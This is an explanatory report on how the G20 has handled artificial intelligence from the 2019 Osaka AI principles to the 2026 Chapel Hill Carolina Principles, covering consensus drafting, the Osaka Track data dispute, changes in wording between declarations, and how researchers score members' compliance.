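# The G20 and AI governance from the 2019 Osaka principles to 2026

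## How the G20 works and how it adopted AI principles in 2019

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum in which the governments of large economies coordinate economic policy and discuss other problems that cross borders. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. The countries are Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their finance ministers and central bank governors began meeting in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and their leaders have held summits since 2008. At the Osaka summit in June 2019, the leaders welcomed five principles for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI), which G20 leaders have reaffirmed in later declarations.

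The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency for a year and sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and circulates draft texts. Japan held it in 2019, followed by Saudi Arabia. The work is divided into two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks run the finance track, with help from bodies such as the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system. Most other business falls under the sherpa track. Sherpas, the leaders' personal envoys, negotiate the leaders' declaration and oversee the work of the other ministries, from trade and labour to digital policy. The G20 took up AI in the sherpa track, through a group of officials called the Digital Economy Task Force in 2019 and now called the Digital Economy Working Group. Non-government "engagement groups" send in advice but do not negotiate.

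G20 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a sentence in a joint text. Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* (2025) says a ministerial declaration is "intended to represent the collective commitment of all G20 members". The presidency may publish what members cannot agree on under its own name, as a chair's statement. Japan did this in June 2019. The trade ministers' joint text has a mild line on the need to handle trade tensions, while the "serious concerns" of "many Ministers" went into the G20's *Chairs' Statement* (2019). Leaders also argued over single words. According to one participant's account in *South countries reject “Osaka Track” legitimising e-com pluri-talks* (Kanth, 2019), an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, the United States opposed any mention of "protectionism" and grudgingly accepted a promise to keep markets open, but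 got the word "fair" into the same passage.

A text adopted through this process is a political promise. No parliament ratifies it, no court can enforce it, and the only penalty for ignoring it is the disapproval of other members.

### From Hangzhou to Osaka

The G20 took up digital policy late. *The G20 Digital Economy Agenda for India* (Jain, 2022) traces this work to a business conference that Turkey arranged alongside the trade ministers' meeting in 2015. China made the digital economy a theme of the Hangzhou summit in 2016, together with innovation and a "new industrial revolution". Germany convened the first meeting of digital ministers in Düsseldorf in 2017 and drew up a roadmap. Argentina hosted the ministers in Salta in 2018 and concentrated on digital government, infrastructure, the gender gap in access to technology and the measurement of the digital economy. It also set up a repository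 where members could share their digital policies.

When the G20's digital ministers (2019) looked back on those three years, they did not single out AI at any stage. The closest they came was a line from Salta about understanding how "emerging technologies" affect markets. Jain likewise lists small firms' adoption of AI among the topics that became prominent only later.

The G20's AI principles came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly high-income countries, which adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) calls the Recommendation the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD then had 36 members. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) reports that six non-members, including Argentina and Brazil, also endorsed the text, as did the Trump administration.

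Japan brought the text to the G20 within weeks. On 8 and 9 June, it hosted the first joint meeting of G20 trade and digital ministers in Tsukuba, and they attached the principles to their joint statement as an annex. The ministers expected AI to promote growth and improve working life. They also listed "societal challenges": upheaval in the labour market, privacy, security, ethical issues, new digital divides and a shortage of skills. The list did not include catastrophic accidents or misuse.

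Three weeks later, on 29 June, the leaders of the G20 (2019) issued a declaration committing themselves to "a human-centered approach to AI" and wrote that they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles". In the next paragraph, they "endorse" a set of principles on infrastructure investment as their "common strategic direction and high aspiration". People commonly say the G20 endorsed the AI principles, and in substance it did, though "welcome" is a less warm word than "endorse".

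AI was one part of a larger Japanese effort to set international rules for data and electronic commerce, which Prime Minister Shinzo Abe called urgent in remarks printed by The Japan Journal. The timing had to do with trade. *G20 Osaka Summit* (Kimura, 2019), a briefing by a Japanese trade economist a few days before the leaders met, gave as background the trade war between the United States and China and the weakening of the rules-based trading system. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *G20 Osaka Summit (Summary of Outcome)* (2019), Abe's remarks on innovation are mostly about data flows and trade rules, with one sentence on the need for trust in applying AI. Japan also wanted recognition for "Society 5.0", its slogan for a human-centred society that joins the physical and virtual worlds, and both ministers and leaders agreed to "share the notion". The AI agreement still mattered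 to the officials responsible for it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019) lists it first among the results and describes it as the first of its kind in the G20.

### What the principles ask, and of whom

The first of the annex's two sections contains the five principles, which Cupać describes as copies of the OECD's. They are addressed mainly to "AI actors", the OECD's term for the organisations and people who build, deploy or operate AI systems.

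| Principle | Example of what it asks |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI to reduce economic, social and gender inequalities and to protect the natural environment |
| Human-centered values and fairness | Provide safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", roughly, room for a person to decide |
| Transparency and explainability | Make people aware when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work |
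| Robustness, security and safety | Keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that others can analyse a system's results |
| Accountability | Answer for the proper functioning of a system, according to one's role |

Under the third principle, a bank that screens loan applications with an AI system should tell applicants that software is involved and explain the factors behind a rejection plainly enough for the applicant to contest it. Under the fourth, the bank should manage risks such as bias at every phase of the system's life. How much it has to do is open in both cases, because the duties apply as "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art". Four of the five principles contain a similar qualifier, and all five state their duties with "should".

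The second section consists of five recommendations to governments:

- invest in AI research and development, and consider investing in open datasets;
- foster a digital ecosystem for AI, including ways to share data safely and legally;
- shape a policy environment that helps AI move from research into use, with room for controlled testing and a review of existing rules;
- build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market, with support for workers whom AI displaces;
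- cooperate internationally, on technical standards among other things.

In the annex's opening line, the G20 (2019) "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations, which in diplomatic drafting means acknowledging that they exist without approving them. The governments therefore backed standards aimed largely at companies and developers, but not the recommendations aimed at themselves. One likely reason is that the recommendation on cooperation calls for governments to work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora", which is awkward for countries outside the OECD. The same recommendation calls for governments to develop comparable metrics and gather evidence on whether anyone is implementing the principles, so the G20 also withheld approval from the annex's only provision for checking implementation.

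### Endorsement by countries outside the OECD

Eleven of the 19 countries in the G20 belonged to the OECD in 2019. Argentina and Brazil were not members but had already backed the OECD's AI Recommendation. The G20 therefore added support from China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

The G20's adoption of the principles can be read as widening a norm, because a text from a club of mostly rich countries now had the support of the largest developing economies and of China, a leading AI power. The text also took political positions. Under the second principle, AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", and under the third, people should be able to challenge an automated decision that harms them. Citizens, companies and other governments can cite those lines against any member that accepted them, and negotiators in other forums can start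 from terms that both the United States and China have used.

Sceptics can answer that the wording was loose enough for governments to accept without giving anything up. The annex does not define human rights or democratic values, so a government that calls its own system democratic does not have to change anything. Nobody has to report on progress. Writing in the same month, Daly and colleagues asked of AI ethics statements in general whether any jurisdiction could enforce them and whether engineers could build them into working systems, and the G20 annex settles neither question.

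Both readings can be true, since vague language is often the most widely adopted. Only governments' later actions can show whether the norm took hold. Three of the six newcomers refused to sign another digital text at the Osaka summit, which offers a comparison for judging how much endorsing the AI principles demanded of them.

### Data Free Flow with Trust and the Osaka Track

Abe had presented "Data Free Flow with Trust" at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019, and The Japan Times (2019) counted it among his "pet projects" for the G20. The idea is that data should cross borders freely, and that people and firms will accept this if governments protect privacy, intellectual property and security. Every member agreed to a version of it in the leaders' declaration. Reaching that agreement required a clause that "legal frameworks, both domestic and international, should be respected",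 which Kanth attributes to the concerns of China, India and South Africa. A country that requires companies to store data domestically could accept this clause without changing its law.

The Osaka Track is a separate process for negotiating rules on digital trade. Its signatories launched it on 28 June in the *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2019). They tied it to talks on electronic commerce that a group of World Trade Organization (WTO) members had announced in Davos, and promised to seek a "high standard agreement". Seventeen G20 members and seven of the eight guest countries signed, but India, Indonesia and South Africa did not.

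The dispute was partly about procedure. The WTO decides by consensus, and since 1998 it has had a work programme on electronic commerce that is open to every member. The Davos group, which had 78 members by the time of Osaka, was negotiating only among its own members. India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, told reporters that data was "a new form of wealth", that talks on it should take developing countries' needs into account, and that they belonged inside the WTO. According to Business Standard's *Data 'new form of wealth'*, he presented this as the view of the BRICS countries as well, although Brazil, China and Russia all signed. India also wanted to protect its own policy. In April 2018 its central bank had told payment companies to store their Indian data only in India, and at the summit President Trump spoke against such localisation rules. According to OrissaPOST's *Sovereign right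 on data to help people's welfare* (2019), trade minister Piyush Goyal had already argued at Tsukuba that countries must have a sovereign right to use their data for their people's welfare, and that a case for free trade is not automatically a case for free flow of data.

Indonesian officials described their decision as an abstention, not opposition. *Indonesia's G20 abstention result of data protection concerns* (Anya, 2019) quotes a foreign ministry director as saying that countries "mastering digital technology" might exploit Indonesians' personal data. Indonesia was still debating a data privacy bill. A second official said the government was still studying cross-border transactions and how to tax them, and could not commit "right now".

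South Africa's reasons are harder to document in its own words from that week. Kanth's unnamed participants said that all three countries saw the Track as an attack on consensus in the WTO, and that developing countries feared losing "policy space", meaning the freedom to build their own digital industries. South Africa's conduct elsewhere fits this. Calandro's *South African Digital Sovereignty at the Crossroad of Securitization and Development* describes how South Africa argued alongside India for suspending the WTO's ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which by one estimate cost South Africa $37 million in revenue, based on the maximum rates WTO rules allowed. In February 2021 the two countries and Namibia questioned the legality of such negotiations among only some WTO members, according to Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce*.

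The three governments were willing to stay out of a text that the host badly wanted when it pointed towards enforceable rules on data and tax. They accepted the AI principles at the same summit, which suggests they expected no comparable disadvantage from them. The inference is weaker for China and Russia, which signed both. The Track committed its signatories only to negotiate, so a state with strict controls on data could join and resist such rules from inside the talks. Palit (2019) similarly argued that India, by staying away, gave up the chance to shape the rules in its favour.

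Those rules took almost seven years to negotiate. On 28 March 2026, 66 WTO members adopted interim arrangements for an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which will enter into force once 45 of them have formally accepted it, according to *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2026). The agreement covers electronic signatures, consumer protection and spam, and it bans the customs duties that India and South Africa wanted to be free to charge. The United States did not join. According to Kanth's *MC14* (2026), the Biden administration had also removed the draft's provisions on cross-border data flows, which were the part closest to Abe's original idea.

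## What G20 declarations said about AI from 2020 to 2026

Every presidency since Japan's has overseen at least one text on digital policy, and most added something on AI. Members negotiate the wording of a joint declaration, so it is good evidence of what they could all accept. A chair's statement is weaker evidence, because the host can include points that other members resisted.

| Presidency | Main text | New content on AI | Form |
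|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Digital ministers' declaration, July | A dialogue on trustworthy AI during the COVID-19 pandemic | Joint declaration |
| Italy, 2021 | Digital ministers' declaration, Trieste, August | Policies to help small firms adopt AI | Joint declaration |
| Indonesia, 2022 | Digital ministers' text, Bali, September | Little; first year of the Digital Economy Working Group | Chair's summary |
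| India, 2023 | New Delhi leaders' declaration, September | A "pro-innovation" approach; talks on international governance | Joint declaration |
| Brazil, 2024 | Digital ministers' declaration, Maceió, September; Rio de Janeiro leaders' declaration, November | AI and inequality; information integrity | Joint declarations |
| South Africa, 2025 | Two ministerial texts, Cape Town, September; Johannesburg leaders' declaration, November | AI for Africa Initiative; a facility to advise governments on AI policy | Chair's statements, then a joint declaration without the United States |
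| United States, 2026 | Innovation ministers' statement, Chapel Hill, September | Carolina Principles; AI Prosperity Compact | Joint statement, apparently without South Africa |

### India and Brazil

India held the G20 presidency in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the New Delhi declaration, the leaders promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that would maximise AI's benefits and take its risks into account. Six months earlier, the British government had used "pro-innovation" in the title of its AI white paper, in which it chose to rely on existing regulators. The EU was meanwhile finishing its AI Act, a binding law with bans and fines. The G20's phrase "regulatory/governance" helped to accommodate both approaches, since a government that disliked regulation could point to the word "governance".

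The leaders also agreed to promote "further discussions on international governance for AI". They named no forum, deadline or goal, but no G20 leaders' text has gone further towards international rules. The United States, China and Russia all accepted the wording. The same paragraph of the declaration lists matters that responsible AI must address, including human rights, safety, bias, regulation and "appropriate human oversight". The leaders repeated this list almost unchanged in their next two declarations.

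Brazil put more weight on inequality and on false information online. The U.S. State Department (2024) listed "information integrity" next to AI on the agenda for the digital ministers' meeting in Maceió. The term refers to the accuracy and reliability of the information people receive, and diplomats use it for a range of problems, including disinformation. The ministers called for more transparency and responsibility from digital platforms. Brazil had in mind its own dispute with the social network X, which its Supreme Court had blocked two weeks earlier after X refused orders to suspend accounts. The ministers also emphasised equitable AI and the reduction of inequality, according to the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), the chair's statement that South Africa published a year later.

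In Rio in November 2024, the leaders repeated the promise to discuss international governance of AI and added that developing countries should have a voice in it. They recognised a role for the United Nations and reaffirmed the G20's own AI principles and the 2021 ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, did not block the declaration but dissociated his government from several parts of it, including what his office called limits on free speech on social networks.

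Labour ministers treated AI mostly as part of a wider change in how people work. At Catania in 2021, they focused on remote work and platform work, in which an app assigns tasks and often sets the pay. At Indore in 2023, they addressed skills shortages and social protection for platform workers. Their declarations combine training with labour protection and "social dialogue", meaning talks between employers, unions and governments.

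### South Africa's task force and the Johannesburg summit

South Africa set up a separate task force on AI, which met in Cape Town on 30 September 2025, the day after the digital ministers met. Both meetings ended in chair's statements. Other governments had evidently worked on the drafts, because the digital ministers' published statement still contains an editing note from the EU about mismatched annexes.

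The task force was mainly concerned with who has the means to build AI. In the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), it asked for datasets in local and indigenous languages and encouraged technology companies to contribute to national AI projects, including in places where they "extract data value". It also affirmed that jurisdictions are entitled to "develop, adopt and regulate AI". The digital ministers spent more time on harm, listing deepfakes, sexual images made without consent, fraud and identity theft as risks of generative AI. They also discussed whether AI companies and platforms should watermark and label AI-generated content.

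Two initiatives came out of this work. The AI for Africa Initiative, developed by the African Union with the South African presidency, is a voluntary platform for expanding Africa's computing power, training, datasets and infrastructure. It relies on voluntary contributions, and the leaders did not specify an amount. UNESCO set up the other initiative, the Technology Policy Assistance Facility, which advises governments on AI policy.

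Some of the wording changed before the leaders of the G20 (2025) adopted it in Johannesburg on 22 November:

| Subject | Task force, September | Leaders, November |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Policy Assistance Facility | "welcomed" | "note" |
| What the facility supports | AI policies that "respect human rights" | AI policies drawing on "global experiences and research" |
| Computing power for Africa | "We will promote access" | "We encourage the promotion of access" |
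| AI for Africa Initiative | "acknowledged" | "welcome the launch" |

The first three changes weaken the text and the last one strengthens it. Some loss was likely, because South Africa wrote the September version in its own name and needed agreement for the November one. The change from the 2023 and 2024 declarations is more important. The Johannesburg leaders promised "international cooperation and further discussions" to unlock AI's potential and mitigate its risks, but they dropped the earlier words "on international governance for AI".

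The United States sent no senior delegation to the foreign ministers' meeting in February, according to Stars and Stripes (2025), and President Trump kept American officials away from the summit in November. He accused South Africa of persecuting its white minority, which the South African government denies. The United States argued that there could be no consensus without it and that South Africa should issue only a chair's statement. The summit still adopted a joint declaration on its first day, although Argentina did not endorse it.

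An American veto during the negotiations therefore cannot explain the missing words. The negotiators may have wanted a text that the next presidency would not reject, or other members may have had their own doubts. The published versions do not show which government asked for each change.

### Chapel Hill and the Carolina Principles

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025. In February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hosted the G20's ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Just before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members not to set up new regulatory organisations to oversee AI development (Rozen, 2026).

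The administration had not settled that question at home. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) describes a debate in Washington over an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body that regulates American stockbrokers.

The request did not survive into the agreed texts. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the document calls on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) gives the same impression. Neither the ministers' statement nor the full text of the principles contains such a clause. What ministers supported, in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), was a preference for using existing rules first. The three principles cover the life of a technology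 from laboratory to market:

- **Discovery and development:** fund foundational research, attract private investment, simplify the paperwork for grants and share what was learned from abandoned projects.
- **Validation and commercialisation:** let companies test products under supervision, including in "regulatory sandboxes", where a regulator relaxes some rules for a trial, and use government purchasing to create early markets.
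- **Adoption:** apply the existing rules of each sector where appropriate, and write new ones only for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address.

Under the principle on adoption, a medical regulator would handle an AI tool that reads X-rays, and the government would look for gaps in medical law before drafting an AI law. Kratsios gave drone delivery as an example of a case that justified a new rule, because aviation rules were not written for large fleets of delivery drones (IANS, 2026). Governments should also consider the "opportunity cost" of delay, meaning the benefits people miss while a technology awaits approval.

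A government that wants to regulate AI could argue within these principles that general-purpose models raise novel considerations and that opportunity cost is only one factor "among other factors". The principles still tilt toward adoption, because they mention the downside of adopting a technology too late but not of adopting it too early.

In their main statement, the G20 ministers (2026) called on members to write their own policies and protect their "national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, though members may still take part in international talks. The Cape Town task force had also defended national choice a year earlier, but as a right to regulate, whereas the ministers at Chapel Hill used it to limit the role of international bodies.

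The statement has one sentence on the 2019 principles, in which ministers "acknowledge the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles". The statement and the Carolina Principles refer to "fundamental freedoms" but not to human rights, and neither mentions disinformation or the United Nations.

Some less noticed passages concern trade. Ministers affirmed that consumers will choose AI models "through free market competition", which suits the United States, whose companies sell many of the leading models. They also agreed to address "unnecessary data localization mandates". India and Indonesia, which had refused to join the Osaka Track in 2019, reportedly attended. They gave up little, because each government can decide which of its mandates are necessary, and the sentence ends with a reference to respecting "applicable legal frameworks".

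The ministers adopted a separate list of nine aims on AI skills, the Prosperity Objectives (G20, 2026), which range from apprenticeships to teacher training. Under these objectives, companies and research institutions support the aims voluntarily through *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), a one-page pledge with a blank space for the signatory's name. A company that signs promises to invest in training and to "seek to expand hiring opportunities", but the pledge sets no figures or dates. Unlike the labour ministers' declarations, neither document mentions unions or social protection.

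The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the result and praised the hosts for building consensus. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Chapel Hill that governments should regulate actual harm and not "theoretical and hypothetical harm". But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the ministers to set up safety tests for AI systems, according to Rozen and Whittington, also of Reuters. The agreed texts encourage supervised testing as a way to bring products to market but do not call for safety tests before a company releases a powerful model.

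### Who agreed, and why

South Africa was almost certainly not among the countries that agreed to the G20 innovation ministerial's statement, although Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries" had agreed and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) makes the same claim in its title. The attendance list in FingerLakes1.com's *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) includes 19 of the G20's 21 members, plus Poland as a guest. The only members not listed are the United States, which hosted the meeting, and South Africa.

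The list begins with "including", so it may not be complete, but other evidence also suggests that South Africa was left out. Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reports that Trump had disinvited the country from the American G20. Three weeks after Chapel Hill, South African foreign minister Ronald Lamola complained that other members were not speaking up about his country's exclusion from G20 meetings in the United States, according to Channel Africa's *Minister criticises G20 silence over SA's exclusion from US meetings*. China spoke up in October, after the United States left South Africa out of the foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta, according to IANS's *China backs South Africa after US leaves it out of G20 ministerial* (2026).

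The texts are issued only on behalf of "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", and the British government's page for the *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) attributes the agreement to ministers "who met in North Carolina". The G20's two most recent major texts on AI therefore each lack a member. The United States chose not to attend the Johannesburg meeting, and South Africa was not invited to the one in North Carolina.

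China agreed to the principles while defending a different policy. Its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that China favours open-source AI, multilateralism and a leading role for the UN in setting standards, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Nothing in the statement prevents China from pursuing these aims elsewhere, and the clause on sovereignty protects its domestic controls. TechRepublic says China signed because both it and the United States want few outside limits on AI, but cites no source. President Xi Jinping's planned meeting with Trump in Washington a few weeks later may also have encouraged China to sign.

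China's consent at Chapel Hill suggests that it saw little there that could hurt it, since it was willing to object to another G20 text at about the same time. It accepted only part of a finance ministers' statement, objecting to language on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

The EU could sign the statement without changing its AI Act, because the statement allows "risk-based approaches" that are consistent with "applicable legal frameworks", and the Act is both risk-based and already law. The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also played down the disagreement. In Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), she says that Americans often reach similar safeguards through court cases, and that the difference is not "so like black and white". The EU was working on a plan for testing models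 before release, and the Trump administration already had a voluntary scheme that could give officials up to 30 days' access to a new model. The Star reported that the United States was using tariffs to press Europe to relax its digital rules, which gave Europe another reason to avoid a quarrel. Virkkunen still called for governments to prepare together for the risks exposed by recent attacks involving rogue AI models.

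### How the wording changed from 2019 to 2026

The verbs G20 texts use for the 2019 principles roughly indicate the principles' standing. Leaders "welcomed" them in Osaka and "reaffirmed" them in New Delhi, Rio and Johannesburg, and ministers "acknowledged" them in Chapel Hill. Promises about international rules also weakened, from "international governance" in 2023 and 2024 to "international cooperation" in 2025 and permission for "engagement in international discussions" in 2026. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge argued that each presidency had strengthened a shared framework for AI and built on its predecessors' work. That fits the period from India to Brazil, but not the weaker governance language from Johannesburg and Chapel Hill. Chapel Hill was a meeting of ministers, though, so leaders could still restore the stronger language.

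The texts also shifted their focus from AI developers to governments. In 2019, the G20 supported standards for the organisations that build and use AI, and only took note of the recommendations to governments. In the Chapel Hill texts, ministers supported a longer version of those recommendations, but reduced the duties of AI developers, such as explaining an automated decision to the person it affects, to general references to "trustworthy" AI.

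Other elements lasted through every change of presidency. The declarations still call for "human-centric" AI and training for workers. Data Free Flow with Trust, Abe's phrase from 2019, appears in the Cape Town and Chapel Hill texts, each time with the condition that made it acceptable in Osaka, respect for domestic and international law. The commitments are also as soft as before. The 2019 principles set out what AI actors "should" do, and the ministers in Chapel Hill listed 24 things that they "aim to" do, with no deadlines and no arrangement for checking progress.

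## What studies show about the effect of G20 commitments on AI

The G20 does not check whether its members carry out their AI commitments, so most of the evidence comes from outside researchers. Some have analysed the wording of declarations, and others have scored what governments did afterwards. The OECD has also collected examples of national policies. In each case, it is hard to tell what governments would have done without the G20. For example, a country that funds AI research a year after promising to do so may already have had the money in its budget.

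### The wording of declarations

In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, the Cambridge researcher Turobov (2025) describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. He writes that "the language of competition, race and rivalry never appears" in their passages on AI governance, and concludes that the members deliberately kept AI apart from their other rivalries. The article does not list the documents or explain how he searched and coded them, so others cannot repeat the analysis.

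Turobov's finding is wrong if taken literally, because in Rome in 2021 the leaders promised to advance the AI principles while considering the needs of small firms, "to encourage competition and innovation". Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov (2022) quote and assess that promise in the *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report*. It refers to competition between companies, though, and Turobov presumably meant rivalry between states. The first two years he covers also add little support. Dawe and colleagues date the G20's first treatment of trustworthy AI to the Buenos Aires summit of 2018, and the line that Turobov quotes from 2016 is about a "New Industrial Revolution" in general. The G20 may have been silent about an AI race in those years partly because it was not yet discussing AI.

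G20 texts would not mention a race even if members were racing, because they are drafted by consensus and no government will sign a text that calls it a rival. The *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026) of IEJ, a South African think tank, describes a trade-off between ambition and agreement in consensus decisions, and accusations are among the first things negotiators give up. The wording also depends heavily on the type of document. The Trump administration called its July 2025 national AI plan "Winning the Race", but the G20 texts it negotiated a year later do not mention a race.

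Friendly language on AI can also coexist with bad relations. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the Chapel Hill agreement "a historic moment of unity." Two months later, the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* listed China's objections and the dispute with South Africa among the barriers to results under the American presidency. A researcher would need drafts or negotiators' accounts to show that members deliberately shielded AI from such disputes, because the finished texts cannot show what members intended.

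The 2026 texts fall outside Turobov's sample, but they make the pattern he found look less stable. In the main statement from Chapel Hill, G20 ministers aim to "strengthen national competitiveness", and in the Prosperity Objectives, the G20 praises AI for improving "productivity, competitiveness, and scientific progress". This language presents countries as economic competitors, which is close to what Turobov said the G20 had avoided, although it is not the language of an arms race and both documents also support international cooperation.

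Turobov also argues that years of cooperative language limit what governments can later do, even where they do little practical work together. The one clear test so far went against him, because the Johannesburg declaration, issued within weeks of his article, dropped the leaders' promise to discuss "international governance" of AI. A weaker claim, that one declaration influences the next, is easier to defend. The IEJ expects negotiators in the G20, the UN and other forums to draw on the Johannesburg text, and the ministers at Chapel Hill acknowledged the 2019 principles. Comparing texts can show this influence, but not whether anyone changed a law or a budget.

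### Compliance scores

The G20 Research Group, a network of scholars and students led from the University of Toronto, has tried to measure what governments do after a summit. It started with the 2008 Washington summit and has worked with a partner institute in Moscow for most of the time since. Analysts choose a small share of each summit's commitments, write a scoring rule for each one, and search public documents and news reports for actions that fit the rule.

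Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, explain the scale. A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. The group then averages the scores and converts the result to a percentage:

P = 50 × (S + 1)

Here S is the score and P the percentage. If every member had made only a partial start on a commitment, its score would be 0, which converts to 50%. Readers can easily mistake this percentage for the share of members that kept the commitment.

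Three of the commitments that the group has scored bear on AI:

| Summit | Promise | What full marks required | Average | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 2021 | Advance the G20 AI Principles, with small firms in mind | Strong action in five policy areas, some of it aimed at small firms | +0.45 | 73% |
| New Delhi, 2023 | Promote cooperation and discussions on AI governance | Some action to promote each | +1.00 | 100% |
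| Rio, 2024 | Work with digital platforms on transparency and responsibility | Strong action in meetings with platforms and with others | +0.57 | 79% |

The rise from 73% to 100% does not show that governments became more serious about AI, because the two teams used very different scoring rules. For the Rome commitment, the Moscow team required concrete steps, such as spending money or amending laws, and did not count taking part in discussions as enough. For New Delhi, the Toronto team accepted discussions, since the leaders had promised little else.

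The Rome score is the more demanding of the two. The leaders had promised to advance the AI principles, but the analysts scored the annex's five recommendations to governments. A country could therefore get full marks even if no company had explained an automated decision to a customer. Some of the evidence was also only loosely about AI. For Argentina, Dawe and colleagues cite 950 million pesos for 68 "knowledge economy" hubs, in a description that does not mention AI. Argentina received +1, while Canada, which had published the first national AI strategy in 2017, received 0.

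#### New Delhi: full marks for everyone

The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave 18 of the 20 members a compliance score of +1 and gave Argentina and Mexico 0, for an average of +0.90, or 95%. By the final report, all 20 members had +1.

To earn full compliance, a member had to act both to promote international cooperation on AI and to further discussions on its governance. Under the criteria in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024), a spoken affirmation counted, and "promote" could mean supporting an effort that already existed. Members did not have to reach an agreement or change a policy.

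Argentina's entry shows how the rule was applied. The evidence includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, held nine days after the assessment period began; a regional conference on AI and "digital sovereignty"; and a UN General Assembly resolution on AI from March 2024. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so every UN member that did not object could claim the same credit. The interim report called Argentina's agreement to it "strong action". The final report added that Argentina had joined a group of countries supporting voluntary principles for AI developers and had taken part in adopting a Council of Europe text. Both events took place before the interim period ended on 19 May 2024, so part of Argentina's improvement came from more thorough research by the analysts, not from anything its government did after the interim assessment.

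A score of 100% shows that all 20 members kept discussing AI governance. This is limited evidence that the commitment had an effect, because governments had many other reasons to discuss AI in the year after ChatGPT appeared. The scores also can't fall much below the maximum, so they don't distinguish members that worked hard from those that only attended a meeting.

#### Rio: a score for holding meetings

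The group chose 13 of the 174 Rio commitments to score, and none of them was on AI itself. The closest was the promise to work with digital platforms on their "transparency and responsibility", which concerns AI mainly through the software that selects and moderates what users see.

Of the 21 members, now including the African Union, 13 received +1 for full compliance, seven received 0, and Mexico received −1. The average score was 12/21, or 0.57, which the formula converts to 50 × (1 + 0.57), or 79%. Only 62% of the members had complied in full, so the conversion makes the result look considerably better.

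The analysts interpreted "work with platforms" as meeting with them. For full marks, a government had to meet a platform's representative and another interested party, and there had to be evidence that it contributed something useful. Wu and Kaur did not require that any platform publish more about its algorithms for a government to earn this score. China and the EU both received +1, although they regulate platforms for very different purposes. Argentina's 0 is based partly on meetings about public access to government information, which is a different kind of transparency.

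#### What the averages can show

Averages over many assessments are less affected by odd individual scores. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026), written by the research group's director, puts average compliance on digital subjects at 75% across 19 assessments, only four points above the 71% average for all subjects. The most recent digital assessments in its table concern the 2021 summit.

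Rapson and Kirton's *AI for Global Governance*, a statistical study from the same group, helps explain why vague promises do well. It used 7,940 past assessments of G20 members and found that governments had fully met 54% of commitments. It estimated that mentioning a date lowered the chance of compliance by 40%, and mentioning a sum of money lowered it by 55%. Promises with a date or a sum are easier to fail, and the G20's AI commitments rarely have either, so high scores would be expected even if the commitments had no effect.

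Rapson and Kirton also found that firmer wording and ministerial meetings on the same subject were each associated with higher compliance. They consider a causal link plausible for both, but ministers may meet most often on subjects where governments already intend to act. Together, the factors in their model explained only 8.3% of the variation in compliance scores, and Rapson and Kirton acknowledge that the rest may be due to unknown causes or chance.

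None of these scores includes a comparison group. A better test would be to score similar countries outside the G20, such as Spain or Singapore, by the same rules and check whether members did more after a summit than non-members.

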